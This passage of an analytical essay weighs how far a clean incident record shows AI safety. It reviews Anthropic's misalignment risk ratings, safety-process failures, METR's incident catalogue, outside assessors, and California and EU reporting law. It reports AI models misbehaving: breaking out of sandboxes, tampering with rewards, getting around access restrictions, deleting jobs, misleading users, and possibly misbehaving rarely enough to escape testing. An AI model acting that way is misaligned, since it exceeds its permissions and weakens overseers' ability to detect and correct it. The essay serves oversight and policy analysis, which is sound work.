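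The method assumes that future questions will resemble the test questions. Attackers choose unusual questions on purpose, so the method could badly underestimate misuse. The trend also applies to only one model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

A model might even deliberately misbehave so rarely that it never fails in testing but fails at least once in wider use. Anthropic tried to measure whether Opus 4.6 could do this. The company told METR that the model performed badly, but put no weight on the result because it thought the test had not brought out the model's full ability.

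### How Anthropic changed its own ratings

Anthropic has published a series of ratings for the risk that a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend, contributes to a catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, gave the first:

| Date | Models covered | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
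| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

In its April update, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and said this standard would not be good enough for more capable models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later pair of models attributes the August change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. The Next Web reports that senior staff disagreed about raising the rating, and that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

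The incidents were evidence about *d*, although The Next Web describes the higher rating as a response to uncertainty, not new evidence. Several of Anthropic's arguments rely on the claim that people would have noticed serious misbehaviour, but the company had just learned that its models had broken into real organisations months earlier without anyone there noticing. That should weaken all of these arguments, even if the break-ins had nothing to do with sabotage. thezvi made much the same objection and leaned towards a rating of "medium".

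The August report also described failures in Anthropic's safety processes. How people discovered them is as interesting as the failures:

| Failure | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Training accidentally took account of models' written reasoning, which could teach them to hide it | Successive reviews, which kept finding causes that earlier ones had missed |
| For several generations of models, a faulty filter let in training data about models that fake good behaviour | Staff were investigating a recent model's odd behaviour |
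| Unmonitored agents had access to very sensitive resources | One of them deleted other jobs, apparently by accident |
| Contractors obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use | An outsider tipped off the company |

The last two failures seem to have been discovered by chance. An unmonitored agent that had quietly copied files would not have drawn attention in the same way. The first failure resembles the frog pond where the catch never falls, since Anthropic repeatedly believed it had found nearly all the causes. The problem affected about 5% of training episodes for Mythos Preview.

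Even so, thezvi found the report moderately reassuring, having expected at least as many mistakes and less openness about them. It is sound to judge a list of failures by whether it is worse than expected. By the same standard, thezvi became less confident after reading Anthropic's arguments for low risk, because they were weaker than expected.

### Reasons for reassurance

The clean record is still some evidence of safety, especially from conspicuous catastrophes, because people would very probably know if an AI model had caused one. Many people are also looking for problems. Anthropic estimates that, at any given time, outsiders are doing the work of dozens of full-time researchers to find serious misalignment in its models.

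Attempts to create misaligned models on purpose suggest that such models are often easy to spot. Some of the models Anthropic created this way misbehaved in one setting but not in another, and models trained to lie about certain things usually admitted it when pressed. Researchers needed intensive extra training to stop one model from readily confessing its hidden goal. If dangerous goals are usually this easy to spot, *d* is high and a clean record is stronger evidence of safety. But most of these experiments used older, less capable models.

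Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a newer experiment. Researchers trained a model on 80 tasks in which it could get rewards by cheating. In simulations, it broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations. Like a match held under a smoke detector, the experiment shows that the tests can detect at least one kind of badly misaligned model, but it doesn't show that they can detect a more careful one.

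Searches of old records have also found fairly little. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic looked through recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox to reach outside systems, though models had made use of some misconfigurations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported more misbehaviour in October, including models that got around access restrictions and fees. The company said the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

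METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. But none of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, so ordinary monitoring could have caught every case if someone had used it. METR cannot rule out much worse cases that companies missed or did not disclose. Of the 24 cases it took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. This probably reflects which companies publish incidents, so a company's absence from the list is poor evidence that its models behave better.

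Some earlier warnings of harm have not come true. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. When it released the model nine months later, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the US Senate that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks, but no such attack is publicly known.

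Anyone who took those warnings seriously should be somewhat reassured. But GPT-2 was far weaker than current models, so its record is weak evidence about them. Amodei's warning about what AI would be able to do has held up better. Anthropic now judges that one of its models could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The absence of attacks may therefore owe a lot to the safeguards, or to how few people want to carry one out.

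### Giving outsiders access

A clean record would mean more if people outside the company could check how hard anyone had looked for problems. METR's early reviews of Anthropic provided only part of that check. For the review of Opus 4.6, METR saw confidential material and asked more than two dozen questions, but Anthropic could veto publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report, and Anthropic could again veto publication. It did not do so either time, but if a developer can block bad reviews, the public can't tell whether an absence of bad reviews is evidence of safety.

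The terms have since improved. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

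Assessors with access can still miss a problem. A resident inspector at Davis-Besse saw rust and boric acid on the reactor head two years before workers found the hole. Assessors' silence is informative if they choose their own samples, measure *d* and publish what they searched. Some of this work has begun. According to thezvi, a METR staff member tried to get past Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those the company already knew about.

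### What the law requires developers to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law counts four kinds of event:

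- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The first three require actual harm. Only the last can cover a near miss, and it excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it. The break-ins in the summer of 2026 did not kill or injure anyone, so the law probably did not require reports of most of them.

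The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to health or property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A near miss, which could have had one of these results but did not, does not count. A voluntary code of practice asks for data on near misses, but only those that may be connected to a serious incident.

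American nuclear plants, by contrast, must report many equipment failures that harm nobody, and the NRC bases its estimates on those reports. A similar duty for AI would require a definition of a near miss that leaves little to the developer's judgement. For example, it could cover any case where a model reaches a system outside its permitted environment or a safeguard is off for longer than a set time. Anthropic's eleven months without filters would have counted under such a rule, whether or not anyone misused the models.

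A reporting duty also covers only the incidents a developer discovers. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that noticing an incident, tracing it and telling the public each have a 50% chance of happening. A law that guaranteed the last step would raise *d* from 12.5% to 25%, so most incidents would still go unreported. From 2027, California must publish an anonymised summary of the reports it receives each year. A year with no reports will be hard to interpret unless developers also disclose how much they monitored.
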